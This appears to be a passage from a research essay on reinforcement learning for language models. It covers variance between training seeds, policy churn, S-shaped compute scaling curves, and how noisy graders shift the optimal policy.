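Repeated training runs can differ in accuracy even when the reward is the same. In most recent measurements, the standard deviation of average accuracy between seeds is around one percentage point. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found 0.72 points over five GRPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. *DAGent* (2026) reports less than 1.6 points on each of three benchmarks for research agents, with three runs per method. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs solved 7.6–8.7%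 of competition mathematics problems on the first try. With 256 tries per problem, the range widened to 43.3–47.8%.

The spread can be much larger on a single benchmark. *SD-Search* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets with thousands of questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on one with 125 questions. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters three times from each of two starting points. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.19 points for one starting point and 1.08 for the other, and reached 3.36 points on a benchmark of questions about charts.

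If single runs have a standard deviation of 3.36 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, so two runs with identical rewards would differ by more than 3 points about half the time. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large. Detecting a 5-point effect reliably on such a benchmark would take about seven or eight runs per reward. This takes a lot of compute for large models, since each of Zheng and colleagues' reasoning-only runs at 32 billion parameters used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours.

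These figures show why Xu would need repeated runs to rule out noise, but they don't establish that his differences were noise, because none of them comes from a model as large as his or from safety benchmarks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same problem in its own comparisons of supervised fine-tuning recipes, which were made without checking how much results varied between runs of a single recipe. That variation turned out to be about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, and the paper concludes that some of the differences it had reported were too small to resolve.

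Technical details unrelated to the reward can matter even more than the seed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied small numerical mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model. Using higher precision in the model's final layer raised the estimated limit of the pass rate under continued training from 52% to 61%. Based on three repeated runs, they put the margin of error for such estimates at about 2 points.

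Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while behavior changes. Zheng and colleagues interpolated between the weights of their loose and strict models and extrapolated beyond both. The average success rate was nearly flat over much of this range, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solved at some points and not at others. Repeated runs with similar scores may therefore produce quite different policies.

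Xu suggests that ties partly explain the variation between runs, because noise in training can push a model from one equally good policy to another. If so, behavior that doesn't affect the reward should vary more between seeds than the reward does. Zheng and colleagues' results with their strictest reward hint at this. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points for the overall share of solved problems, but 3.3 points for the share of wrong answers and crashes on hard problems. However, the second figure covers fewer problems, and under the looser reward it was only 0.7 points.

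### Policy churn

Researchers saw abrupt policy changes in game-playing agents before they studied them in language models. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues examined agents that estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. On Atari games, the preferred action changed in a large fraction of states within a few learning updates, although the reward stayed the same. The researchers think the most likely cause is the high variance of updates to deep networks. They also suggest that these changes may help the agent by making it try more actions.

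*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update changes the network's outputs even for states outside the training batch. Changes in estimated values then alter the policy, which alters later value estimates.

Churn depends on near-ties much as the jumps in the theory do, but it comes from errors in learning, not from a change in the reward. Most language models sample their responses instead of choosing the one with the highest estimated value. The sampling probabilities vary continuously with the weights, so a small update normally changes how often a response appears without replacing it.

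A trained policy can also be fragile when its network is damaged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, found that removing 20% of the channels in certain layers nearly destroyed an agent's performance on a simulated shopping site. This damages the policy directly, so it doesn't show how a new policy would respond to a change in the reward.

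### Why the theorems needn't describe trained models

The theorems about jumps concern exact optima, and trained language models are often far from optimal. Under Zheng and colleagues' strictest reward, an optimal policy would write a correct and fast program for every problem that has one. The models they trained with that reward failed more than half of their attempts at hard problems. Any program accepted by a stricter one of the six rewards was also accepted by all the looser ones. Stricter training still added many wrong programs, although one might expect it only to remove slow ones.

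More training would not necessarily close the gap. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve,

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C₀/C)ᵇ),

where C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the level that the curve approaches. C₀ is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and b determines how steep the curve is. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. But for the best method in their comparison, A was only 0.61, whereas a policy that always answered correctly would reach 1.

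The curve also shows how incomplete training can be mistaken for a change of optimum. Suppose two versions of a reward both raise the pass rate from 0.3 to a final value of 0.6, with b = 1, but C₀ is 1,000 GPU-hours for one and 2,000 for the other. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rates are 0.50 and 0.45. After 20,000, they are 0.586 and 0.573. An early comparison would suggest that changing the reward substantially affected the final model, when it mostly affected the speed of learning.

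Stopping training early can also hide an effect. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the models trained under the six rewards were still clustered after 400 steps. By step 3,600 they had spread out in order of strictness, and by step 6,400 they were further apart. This resembles the two-room problem, where longer training makes the change at the tie steeper.

The starting model also limits how far training can go. If a response has a probability of 0.1% and training samples eight responses to the prompt once, as in Xu's experiments, the response has only a 0.8% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the algorithm can't reinforce it directly, however high its reward. The response might still become more common if training reinforces similar behavior on other prompts.

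None of this guarantees that trained policies change smoothly. As in the steering example, a trained model can stay near an old solution until that solution disappears, so it can jump at a different reward than the exact optimum does.

Noisy graders are a good place to look for a jump because the point where the optimal policy switches is known. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability u and rejects a right one with probability v, the average reward is u for a wrong answer and 1 − v for a right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses this linear relationship to correct for the errors. When u + v is below 1, right answers still earn more on average, so even frequent errors leave the optimal policy unchanged. All answers tie when u + v = 1, and wrong answers are optimal above that.

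*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether real training has a threshold beyond which learning suddenly fails or reverses. When u + v is close to 1, right and wrong answers receive almost the same average reward, so a run of fixed length should move the model only slightly in either direction. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation doesn't amplify this small difference, because the grader's random errors keep the standard deviation large. The change across the threshold should therefore be gradual in a short run and steeper in longer ones.
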